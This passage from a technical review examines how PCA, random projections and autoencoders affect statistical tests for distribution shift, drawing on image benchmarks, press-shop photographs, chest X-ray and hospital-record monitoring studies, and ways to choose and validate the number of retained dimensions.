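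The outcomes are not independent, though, because each split divides the same 20,000 images. At the largest sample size, two splits share about half of their new images. But all the reductions were tested on the same splits, so the differences between their rates are less noisy than the rates themselves.

The five splits also leave out some sources of variation. Rabanser and colleagues used the same training data in every run, so the results don't show how much PCA or the trained autoencoder would change with another training sample. The paper doesn't report how the SRP results vary between random matrices, each of which would omit different colour values.

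False alarms also affect the ranking, since a method that raises more of them appears to detect more shifts. Rabanser and colleagues ran comparisons without a shift as a check, but their tables of detection rates don't include the results. With frozen reductions and separate training data, every method's false alarm rate should have been at most 5%. The KS test with Bonferroni correction can have a rate well below 5% when the dimensions are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Raw pixels were therefore at a disadvantage beyond the larger number of tests. A correction that accounted for correlation might have raised their detection rates, and the comparison doesn't show how much of a reduction's advantage would then remain.

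All four reductions had K = 32, and both autoencoders used the same small convolutional encoder. An architecture that suits small images may not suit large ones. Reducing the input to 32 values also compresses large images more, by a factor of 1,568 for a grey X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels, compared with about 25 or 96 for inputs of 784 or 3,072 values. A small object takes up a smaller share of a large image, so a ranking based on changes to whole images of digits, animals and vehicles may not hold for lesions.

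### A press shop with large images

Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023) applied the same pipeline to much larger images in *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering and the carmaker Audi. They used 6,131 photographs of metal parts from a press shop, taken by three types of camera, and a classifier that separates normal parts from faulty ones. Each photograph had 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in three colours, or about 3.1 million values, which the network reduced to 2,048.

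The study compares an "untrained autoencoder" with a "trained autoencoder", but these names had different meanings in the earlier benchmark. The first is a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, with untrained weights. The second appears to be an inner layer of the parts classifier, which was trained to tell good parts from bad ones, not to rebuild images. The comparison is therefore closer to one between random features and classifier features. It includes neither PCA nor random projections.

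Jin and colleagues used 80% of the photographs as the reference sample and altered the remaining 20%, about 1,200 images, to imitate six camera faults:

- salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white pixels over the image
- random noise of up to 20 grey levels
- Gaussian blur
- motion blur
- underexposure
- overexposure.

With either network, KS and MMD both detected all six faults, and the paper reports every p-value as 0. The p-values were also 0 when the new sample contained only faulty parts, and when all its photographs came from a camera type missing from the reference sample.

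These results show that an untrained network can detect obvious camera faults in large industrial photographs. They don't show which of the two networks is better, because every shift was easy enough for both to detect. Smaller samples or weaker faults might have revealed a difference. Jin and colleagues varied the sample size and recommend at least 600 images, but they used a different reduction, so that number may not apply to either network.

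Jin and colleagues judge the untrained network the worst when the new images had no alterations, but their reasoning is mistaken. It gave p-values of 0.12 with MMD and 0.10 with KS, while the trained network gave 0.77 and 1.00. They expect a p-value close to 1 when nothing has changed, but p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no shift, so values around 0.1 are unremarkable. After a Bonferroni correction, values of 1 are common because the adjusted p-value can't exceed 1. Neither network raised a false alarm, and one comparison for each test is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

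From the description, the reference photographs seem to have also been the classifier's training data, which may cause false alarms. None occurred here, but a single random split is weak evidence that they won't.

### PCA as a default

*CHASM* (2026), a more recent paper on detecting the moment at which a stream of data changes (changepoint detection), uses PCA as a default without testing it against other reductions. For streams with many dimensions, the experiments apply PCA before any detector, so every detector receives the same reduced data. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it can't show whether they would have done better with another reduction.

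*CHASM* prefers PCA to random projection and two other alternatives because it needs no offline training, takes little computation and "empirically generalises well across modalities". The first two reasons don't favour PCA over random projection, which also needs no training and doesn't require an estimate of the covariance matrix. Only the claim about generalising across types of data could favour PCA, and testing it would require running the same detectors on data reduced by each method.

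## Do real shifts fall in the discarded directions?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that one can easily construct a shift that changes the inputs but not the distribution of the codes. They speculate that such shifts hardly ever occur unless an adversary designs them, but they don't test this. Much of a broken sensor's effect may fall in directions that ordinary PCA discards, and this argument for using the trailing components suggests the opposite.

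The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the speculation concerns only shifts that leave the codes exactly unchanged. A mean shift in an arbitrary direction almost always changes the codes, but a shift can leave them unchanged by accident, as with the new text label in a corner that was always black. For most real shifts, it is more useful to ask how much of the signal the codes retain.

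### Erased, weakened or harmless

A monitor can fail to help its operator in several ways, which call for different remedies.

| What happens to the shift | Effect of more data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reduction erases it | Alarms stay at the false-alarm rate | A text label in pixels that PCA ignores |
| The reduction keeps too little of it | Alarms become more frequent | A small, equal movement along all 100 directions of the earlier example |
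| The codes show it, but the model is unaffected | Alarms become more frequent, and accuracy stays the same | The COIL-100 objects photographed from new angles |

When a single test raises no alarm, the operator can't tell whether the reduction erased a shift or only weakened it. Repeating the test with larger samples can show which happened, if the operator has enough data. But a shift that appears only in large samples may have been small from the start. To find out whether compression weakened it, the operator also has to test the raw inputs or another reduction.

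In their chest X-ray experiments, Badea and colleagues built a shift that PCA would erase. They reduced a classifier's 1,024 internal features to 64 principal components, then moved the features only along a direction outside those 64. The test on the reduced features detected no shift in any of six trials, with p-values between 0.56 and 0.87.

The same team got very different results with ordinary alterations to the images. They applied ten kinds, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness, at three strengths to the inputs of two classifiers. With 200 images per sample, the test on the PCA codes detected a shift in 58 of 60 cases. Both misses occurred at the lowest strength, and the test detected the same kinds of alteration when they were stronger. The PCA codes therefore preserved some effect of all ten kinds, which supports Rabanser and colleagues' speculation. But the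 alterations were simulated, and the team applied PCA to the features of a trained network. Such a network may turn a change in fine detail into a change in its leading features, so PCA on the pixels might have missed more.

### Chest X-rays in use

Kore and colleagues studied a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers with a pretrained autoencoder, added the classifier's 14 outputs and ran an MMD test. Each sample had 500 images from a period of about 30 days, with another 30 days between the two periods. The test detected the shift after a delay. Because the test combined the autoencoder's code with the classifier's outputs, the result doesn't show whether the code alone would have been enough. Kore and colleagues also didn't correct the p-values for repeated testing, so an isolated low value would be weak evidence of a shift.

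The same method detected an increase in the share of men with 4,000 images per sample but missed it with 500, so the map had preserved at least some of that shift. In other simulated changes to the mix of patients, combining the image code with the classifier's outputs was usually more sensitive than using the image code alone, and the outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the combination.

Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. Replacing 5% of the new sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, though much of it follows from the sizes of the groups. By the limit given earlier for changes in the mix of patients, replacing a fraction x of the new sample with members of a group whose share of the reference sample is s moves the mean of any code dimension by at most

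x√((1 − s)/s)

reference standard deviations. The younger patients made up 6% of the population and the older ones 62%, so the limits are 0.20 for the 5% replacement and 0.23 for the 30% replacement. The two shifts were therefore about equally large at most, despite the different percentages.

Group size doesn't explain why the method detected an increase in inpatients more easily than an increase in outpatients. Outpatients made up 19% of the population and inpatients 57%, so for the same percentage the limit is more than twice as high for outpatients. Perhaps outpatients' X-rays look less distinctive, so no code dimension comes near the limit. Or the autoencoder may have failed to encode what distinguishes them. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it includes no test on the raw images.

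Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) combined image codes with other information to monitor a chest X-ray classifier in *CheXstray*. They used a variational autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild images while keeping its codes close to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Using data from a Spanish hospital, they trained on images from 2007 to 2012 and monitored a stream of 11,509 images from 2014, in which they also simulated drift. They computed a KS statistic for each continuous variable, including the code dimensions and the patient's age, and a chi-squared statistic for categories such as sex. They then standardized and weighted these statistics to form one score.

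This score broadly followed the classifier's AUROC, which suggests that unlabelled data can signal a decline in performance. But because the score combines the image code with other inputs, this agreement doesn't show how much the image code contributed. The hospital's dataset also began to switch early in 2014 from labels extracted automatically from reports to labels assigned by radiologists, so measured performance could have changed even if the images and the classifier's predictions did not.

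### Hospital records

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Its inputs are daily averages of 91 features, including laboratory results, over six days.

They compared PCA, kernel PCA (a nonlinear version), sparse random projections and the model's own output as reductions, but only on artificial shifts made by adding noise or swapping features. The model's output with MMD did best, so they used that combination on the real changes. Their results on those changes show what reached the model's predictions, but not what PCA or a random projection would have preserved.

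In February 2015, two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one, and the change caused no alarm. If the mortality model barely responds to troponin, its predictions would hardly change, so testing them for shift would not reveal the switch. The switch could still be harmful, because the same reading on the new test may imply a different risk of death.

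Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's initial lockdown. Pooling data over time can weaken a temporary shift whatever the reduction. Suppose the mean moves for one month out of six and the reference sample is very large. The pooled sample has six times as many patients as that month alone, but its mean moves only a sixth as far. The signal is proportional to the sample size and to the square of the movement, so pooling reduces it to a sixth of what that month alone would give.

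### Which shifts harm predictions

None of the four reductions is designed to favour harmful shifts, because the deployed model plays no part in any of them.

For a model whose score is a weighted sum wᵀx, a mean shift d moves the average score by wᵀd, while a linear reduction moves the codes by Uᵀd. Unless w lies in the retained subspace, some mean shifts change the average score without changing the codes. In the 100-direction example, suppose the score is one leading coordinate plus four times one trailing coordinate. A shift of 0.3 along the trailing direction moves the average score by 1.2, or a third of its standard deviation. With 200 inputs per sample, a test on the ten leading components raises an alarm 5% of the time, while a test on the score itself detects the shift 91% of the time.

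A change in the score isn't always harmful. If a hospital begins to receive sicker patients, a good model should predict higher risks. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), the definition of harm starts from the model's loss, a measure of its error. Let Z₀(x) be the average loss for patients with inputs x before the shift, and Z₁(x) the average loss afterwards. The change in average loss is then

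(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new inputs. The first bracket is the effect of the shift in inputs, and the last term is the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. A shift in the inputs is therefore harmful if it makes inputs with a high Z₀ more common. Estimating Z₀ requires outcomes, at least for past patients, and PCA and autoencoders ignore them.

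A model can also harm some patients while its average performance stays stable. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, where the small overall difference may conceal a large one in a subgroup. Their method tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup above a chosen size. Kore and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they simulated a larger share of patients from one hospital site. Average performance scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

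In the Toronto records, a change to a small part of the input may have mattered clinically. Doctors at one hospital began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. (The paper gives conflicting dates for the two changes.) After each change, the model's AUROC fell for several groups of patients, including by about 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. After the BNP change, it also fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system.

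If each test were one of 91 standardized features given to PCA, it would hold 1.1% of the total variance. A reduction that keeps 80% of the variance could discard nearly all of a test's share, unless the test is strongly correlated with other features. The size of the harm is uncertain because some subgroups were small, and the reported errors appear to come from retraining the model with different initial weights, which doesn't account for chance differences between patients. Other things at the hospital may also have changed at the same time.

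### Do alarms predict harm?

Badea and colleagues tested directly whether the size of a detected shift predicts harm. They measured harm as an increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. For each signal, they fitted a simple relation between its size and the harm, using nine kinds of image alteration and one classifier. They then used that relation to predict how much the tenth kind would harm the other classifier.

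| Signal used to predict the harm | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|
| None (average harm in the other nine kinds) | 0.0148 |
| Change in the mean of the PCA codes | 0.0153 |
| MMD on the PCA codes | 0.0164 |
| Random projection of shrunken images | 0.0148 |
| Change in the mean predicted probabilities | 0.0068 |

When harm was measured by the Brier score, neither the PCA codes nor the random projection predicted it better than assuming average harm. The predicted probabilities did much better, partly because the Brier score is computed from them. When harm was measured by loss of AUROC instead, MMD on the PCA codes had 57% of the error from assuming average harm, while the probabilities had 163%. These later comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that an operator has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing what to monitor.

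The team also constructed shifts that change predictions by looking for the shortest movement of the internal features that raises the scores of all five diseases by a fixed amount. An increase of 1 multiplies the predicted odds of each disease by 2.7. In the two original classifiers, the test on PCA codes detected five of six such shifts. In two other networks, it detected none of six, although the four larger ones worsened the Brier score and a test on the outputs detected all four. A movement that is short compared with the features' normal variation can still change every prediction, so a shift can be harmful and hard to detect in the codes without being large or involving an adversary. These results do not establish how often real shifts move the features this way.

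### Ordinary fluctuation

Normal operation also produces shifts. Hospitals see fewer patients on weekends and more infections in winter, and staff will soon ignore a monitor that treats each of these changes as a fault. If these shifts stayed within the leading components, an operator could monitor the trailing ones with few false alarms.

*Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* examines this with simulated systems that have several normal states. When the current state is known, new data can be compared with a reference for that state, and the trailing components are the most sensitive to a change, as in Tveten's simulations of single-state systems. Otherwise, the reference has to be the average of all states, so even normal data look shifted. In the study, a change therefore counts as detectable only to the extent that it exceeds the largest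 difference between a normal state and that average. By this measure, the trailing components kept some sensitivity to changes in correlation when there were three normal states, but no component had any when there were seven.

Ordinary fluctuation can therefore remove the advantage of the trailing components. But the simulations don't show which components real fluctuation affects. In one version, the normal states differed by the same kind of change that the monitor had to detect, so components that revealed the change also revealed switching between normal states. In the other, the states had unrelated random correlations, which mostly cancel in the average, so the principal components of that average have little meaning. In the simulated chemical plant that Tveten and Glad used, by contrast, slow normal drift caused false alarms in the leading components.

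Whether a shift falls in a discarded direction also depends on the period the reference data cover. Take a trailing direction with variance 0.25 in the 100-direction example, and suppose the system has two equally common states whose means lie 6 units apart along it. If the reference data include both states, the variance along this direction is 0.25 + 3² = 9.25, which makes it the leading component. The mean of a new sample from only one state then differs from the reference mean by about one standard deviation. If the reference data include only one state, the direction stays trailing, and the mean of a new sample from the other state differs by 12 standard deviations. PCA with ten leading components would miss that shift, while a test on the trailing components would raise an alarm for a normal change of state.

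A longer reference period therefore tends to move ordinary fluctuation into the leading components. An operator who knows which state applies can instead use separate references for weekdays, seasons or scanners. In real traffic data, the non-stationarity study first grouped the normal patterns within working days, then detected a weekend and the start of a bank holiday as anomalies.

### A measurement that would settle the question

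Field studies can show that a monitor found or missed a particular shift. To learn how often PCA discards real shifts, researchers would have to measure where many of them lie in the spectrum of the reference data. For changes in the mean, the measurement could proceed as follows:

1. Collect documented changes from maintenance records, software updates, new laboratory tests and known outbreaks. A collection based on past alarms would leave out the shifts that monitors miss.
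2. For each change, fit PCA with all components on data from before it, and estimate the variance along each component on separate data.
3. Calculate the standardized shift along each component and square it.
4. Add up these squares from the leading component to the last, and report what share of the total lies within the components that hold, for example, the first 80% of the variance.
5. Use the outcomes, once they arrive, to record whether the model's predictions became worse, including in subgroups.

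The third step needs a correction for chance, because otherwise the many trailing components would seem to contain most of every shift. Even without a shift, the squared difference between the means of two samples of sizes n and m, divided by the variance, averages 1/n + 1/m along each component. With 3,072 components and 4,000 images per sample, these chance differences add up to about 1.5, while a true shift of 0.6 standard deviations along one component contributes only 0.36. Subtracting the expected amount leaves a random error of roughly 0.05 in the total.

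Researchers would need to do a similar analysis of variances and of pairs of components to study changes in noise or correlation. They would also have to report how they scaled the variables.

The hospital studies above report real shifts only in autoencoder codes or model outputs, so they don't measure how a shift divides among the principal components of the inputs. Badea and colleagues come closer. For each of their 30 image alterations, they measured how much of the change in a classifier's features lay in the five directions that affect its selected outputs. The median share was about 13% of the squared length, compared with 0.5% for a random direction. This analysis divides the changes by their relevance to the model. Dividing real shifts by variance in the same way would come close to answering the question.

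A large part of the drift in the ageing gas sensors described earlier fell in the discarded directions. The retained components may also have changed, in which case a test on them could still have detected the drift.

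## How many dimensions to keep, and whether to combine reductions

Operators have to choose K, the number of dimensions to keep, without knowing where shifts will lie. A larger K makes the reduced data more likely to contain the shift, but each added dimension also makes a given amount of signal harder to detect.

### What each extra dimension costs

The figures below are the approximate values of the signal λ needed for 80% power, calculated for a chi-squared test with a known covariance matrix and a 5% false-alarm rate.

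| Dimensions tested | Signal needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 32 | 25 |
| 100 | 41 |
| 3,072 | 200 |

Going from 10 to 100 dimensions improves detection only if it increases the signal by a factor of about 2.5. Reducing a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 dimensions to 32 improves detection if at least an eighth of the signal remains. Extra dimensions weaken the test more when the operator has to estimate the covariance matrix from the samples.

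Extra dimensions reduce power less for separate KS tests with Bonferroni correction than for the joint test. If the added dimensions haven't shifted, going from 10 dimensions to 100 increases the data needed to detect a gap of a given size by 38% with separate tests and by a factor of 2.5 with the joint test.

Computing time can also limit K. *CHASM* applies PCA to inputs with many dimensions because some of the detectors it compares have to invert or decompose large matrices. A value of K chosen for that reason is weak evidence of how many dimensions are best for detecting shift.

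### What a variance percentage measures

Many operators set K by a rule such as "keep 80% of the variance" or "keep 95%". If PCA keeps 80%, the average squared error of the reconstructed inputs is 20% of the total variance. The rule therefore controls how well PCA reconstructs old data, but it doesn't depend on the shift, the sample size or the test.

In the 100-direction example, a rule that keeps 80% of the variance retains the ten leading directions, a 95% rule retains 78 directions and a 99% rule retains 96. The 78 include 68 of the 90 trailing directions, selected by chance because all 90 have the same variance. Under the 95% rule, the power to detect the leading shift falls from 0.99 to 0.79. The power to detect the trailing shift is 0.79 if the shifted direction is among the 68 and 0.05 if it isn't, which averages to 0.61.

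Different rules can also give very different answers for the same data. *On the number of principal components in high dimensions* (2017) compares three of them on gene-expression data. Looking for the "elbow", where the variances stop falling steeply, gives 2 components, and an 80% rule gives 17. The paper's own test, which examines the lengths of the residuals after removing k components, gives 9. Removing too few components leaves a tail of long residuals, and removing too many leaves a tail of short ones. The test separates structure from noise in one dataset, which is a different task from detecting a change.

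*Evaluating stationarity via change-point alternatives with applications to fMRI data* (2013) detected changes in brain scans using very few principal components, although explaining 80% of the variance would have required more than 50,000. According to the paper's theory, a large enough change tends to alter the estimated components so that a small number is often enough. This doesn't apply to PCA fitted only on old data, because the change can't affect those components.

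García de la Garza, Sauerbrei and Goldsmith (2026), in *Two Sample Test for Eigendecompositions of Functional Data*, recommend a 99% rule and report good power over a wide range of K, though they acknowledge that a small K can miss differences in later components and a large K can lower power. Their test, designed for recordings of neurons in a mouse, fits PCA to both samples together and compares the covariance matrices of the scores. Its statistic is the largest standardized difference between matching entries of the two matrices. Going from 10 components to 100 raises the number of distinct entries from 55 to 5,050, but only doubles the part of the threshold that depends on K, from 8.4 to 16.9. A test that sums over all entries would probably be more sensitive to the choice of K.

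### PCA before a test for loops and holes

Kaleche's August 2026 preprint uses PCA in one case for a purpose other than detection. The study monitors text embeddings, the vectors a language model computes to represent texts, in windows of 200. One of its detectors uses persistent homology, which finds loops in a cloud of points and records the range of distances over which each loop persists.

Before this step, Kaleche uses PCA to reduce each window to its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe its points locally. For 384-dimensional embeddings this was about 8, whereas keeping 90% of the variance would have taken 160 components. Kaleche reduces the embeddings because loops in the unreduced ones looked no different from those in Gaussian data with the same covariance. It states that the detection task itself does not support the reduction.

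The evidence is a simulated attack that makes the texts in a window less diverse and then restores the original mean and covariance. As the number of components rose, the detector separated attacked windows from normal ones better:

| Components kept | 5 | 9 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The study's main setting, about nine components, was close to the worst. But most of the dependence on the number of components came from how the detector summarized the loops. When Kaleche instead added up how long all the loops persisted, the AUROC was already 0.97 with nine components. Simpler statistics, computed without loops, reached 1.00 at every dimension.

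These results cover only PCA before persistent homology, on text and against one constructed attack, so PCA may still help before a KS or MMD test. They also show that a poor result at one value of K may be due to the test statistic, so an operator should vary both K and the statistic.

### Letting the data choose

For their truncated kernel test, Cui and colleagues choose the number of terms d on separate training data. For each d up to a limit, which was 5 in the simulations, they compute

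D_d / √tr(Γ_d²).

Here D_d is the truncated estimate of squared MMD, multiplied by the sample size, and Γ_d is the estimated covariance matrix of the first d terms, scaled for the sizes of the two samples. The denominator is proportional to the statistic's standard deviation when there is no shift. A term with signal raises the numerator and a term with only noise raises the denominator, so they keep the d with the largest ratio. They decided against choosing d by the gaps between eigenvalues, because a tiny estimated gap may only mean that two eigenvalues are equal.

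The training data have to include examples of the shift. In the simulations, Cui and colleagues doubled the samples so that the test lost no data. A monitor with a fixed number of new inputs would have to split them between choosing directions and testing. In the 100-direction example, testing all the directions on all the data detects either shift 73% of the time. Halving the data reduces the signal to 18. If the first half always identified the right set of directions, testing the ten leading ones on the second half would detect the leading shift 85% of the time, but testing the 90 trailing ones would detect the trailing shift only 36% of the time. Splitting helps when the shift lies in a small set of directions that the first half can identify. An operator can avoid splitting by choosing the components for an assumed set of changes, as in tailored PCA.

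Another approach tries to remove ordinary variation before ranking the directions. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Corrected kernel principal component analysis for model structural change detection*, point out that the covariance of a sequence containing changes is the sum of two parts: the variation within each stable stretch, and the differences between the stretches. Ordinary PCA ranks directions by the sum, so it can lose a change in a direction that otherwise varies little. Their correction works as follows:

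1. Compute the covariance of the whole sequence of n observations.
2. Cut the sequence into segments of about √n observations, compute the covariance within each and average the results. Few segments contain a change, so this average mostly measures ordinary variation.
3. Subtract the average from the first covariance, and keep the leading eigenvectors of the difference.

The kernel version does the same with the features of a kernel, so it can also find changes that leave the mean and covariance as they were. To choose K, Yu and colleagues take the largest k for which

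(λ_{k+1} + c) / (λ_k + c) ≤ 0.5,

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the difference and c is a small constant, about 0.013 for 800 observations. If the eigenvalues are 0.2, 0.001 and 0.0001, the two ratios are 0.07 and 0.94, so K is 1. Without c, the second ratio would be 0.1, and the rule would treat the drop between two negligible eigenvalues as meaningful.

In one of their simulations, the distribution of 800 observations of 200 variables switched seven times between Gaussian and uniform. The table gives the average number of changes that each of three detectors reported.

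| Detector | No reduction | Kernel PCA, 95% of variance | Corrected kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Divisive (based on distances) | 0.7 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| KCP (based on a kernel) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| MultiRank (based on ranks) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The correction made a large difference, but part of the gain may come from the choice of K, since ordinary kernel PCA used the 95% rule and the corrected version used the ratio rule. The corrected version also led to false detections. In another setting with seven changes, a fourth detector reported an average of 10.6 changes.

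The correction also does not guarantee that a small shift in a trailing direction will stand out. If the linear version is applied to the 100-direction example, with the two samples of 200 joined into one sequence, a trailing shift of 0.3 adds 0.0225 to the variance along its direction. The random error left along each leading direction after the subtraction is about 0.14, six times as large, so the leading directions would probably still rank first.

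The method selects directions in which the data differ, so an operator would have to either apply it to separate data or repeat the whole procedure for every shuffle in a permutation test.

### Testing the retained and discarded parts together

An operator who can't predict where a shift will lie can test both the leading and the trailing directions. In the 100-direction example, one chi-squared test could cover the ten leading directions and another the 90 trailing ones, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Together they would raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The table compares this combination with single tests at 5%, for a total signal of 36. The figures are calculated, assuming 200 inputs per sample and a known covariance matrix.

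| Where the signal lies | 10 leading | 90 trailing | Both, at 2.5% each | All 100 jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading direction | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| One trailing direction | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Half in each part | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Equally in all 100 directions | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

For shifts in a leading direction, the combination does almost as well as the better single test and much better than the joint test. It does 9 points worse than the better single test when the shift is in a trailing direction.

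The two tests needn't have equal false-alarm rates. With a 1% rate for the test on the leading directions and 4% for the test on the trailing ones, the power is 0.98 for the leading shift and 0.73 for the trailing one. In this example, the combination matches the joint test on trailing shifts and is much better on leading ones. The operator has to choose how to split the false-alarm rate before seeing the new sample.

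With real images, the test on the discarded part is much weaker. PCA with 32 components discards 3,040 directions of a CIFAR-10 image. For a signal of 36 in those directions, the chi-squared test at the 2.5% level has power of only about 0.07, even with a known covariance matrix. A test on the average reconstruction error would help detect added noise but, as explained earlier, not small mean shifts.

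Separate tests on the two parts can't detect a new correlation between a leading and a trailing direction. A random projection mixes the two parts, so adding one as a third code could reveal it. With codes of 32 numbers each, going from one code to two raises the number of KS tests from 32 to 64, and detecting a gap of a given size then takes only about 10% more data.

### The case against combining

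Each added test brings another threshold to set and maintain. If a monitor runs once a week with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises 2.6 false alarms a year on average. Two independent tests at 5% each would raise false alarms in about 5.1 weeks a year. Correcting for the second test brings the number back to 2.6 but makes each test less sensitive, which is a loss if nearly all shifts lie in the part of the data that one test covers.

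The correction limits alarms raised when nothing has changed, but not alarms about real, harmless changes, which a test on trailing components is especially likely to raise. Staff have to explain each alarm, and a shift along thousands of low-variance directions is harder to trace to a cause than a change in average brightness. The benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues doesn't measure this extra work, because it counts every detected shift as a success.

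One compromise is to send the two kinds of alarm to different people. A shift in the retained part could lead to a review of the model, while a shift in the discarded part could first lead to a check of sensors and software. This reduces the burden on clinicians or other users, but the operator still has to investigate both kinds of alarm.

### Checking the choice with injected shifts

Before deployment, an operator can measure how well each reduction, value of K and combination would work on the actual data:

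1. Set aside reference data that played no part in fitting the reductions, and repeatedly draw pairs of samples of the size that monitoring will use.
2. Run every test on unaltered pairs and count the alarms. With 400 independent pairs and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points.
3. Alter one sample in each pair by a known amount. The list should include plausible faults, such as noise, blur, a changed unit or a different mix of patients.
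4. Include shifts that lie only in discarded directions. For PCA, take a vector d, subtract its projection onto the retained components, U(Uᵀd), and add what remains to every input.
5. Record how often each test raises an alarm, and whether the model's predictions or errors change.
6. Repeat the procedure with several random seeds for the projections, the encoders and the training of any autoencoder.

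For images, clipping pixel values to the valid range in the fourth step can move part of the shift back into the retained subspace, so the operator should compare the codes before and after the change. For an autoencoder, the operator has to search for changes that barely move its codes.

The unaltered pairs help show whether an alarm is related to the shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports 106 cases without a valid detection time, because the alarm came too early or also occurred on a matched stream without a shift. Without this control, some of these cases could have been counted as successful detections. The paper attributes 33.5% of the variance in detection delay to the random seed and noise. Even with 20 seeds per configuration, the smallest difference in delay detectable with 80% power was 13.9 steps. Halving that difference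 would take about 80 seeds per configuration.

The fifth step should use the false-alarm rate planned for deployment, because an AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. In Kaleche's study, the first version of the loop detector had an AUROC of about 0.7 but detected only 6% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The check should also cover the kernel's bandwidth. On the same attack, MMD had an AUROC of 0.60 with the usual median rule and 1.00 when Kaleche set the bandwidth to a quarter of the median distance or less. An operator who compared reductions using only the median rule could have mistaken a poor bandwidth for a poor reduction.

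Choosing K from these results doesn't affect the false-alarm rate in use, because the choice doesn't involve the new sample. But it makes the measured power of the chosen setting slightly too high, since the highest of several noisy estimates is partly due to luck. To correct for this, the operator can choose the setting on one half of the held-out data and measure its power on the other half.
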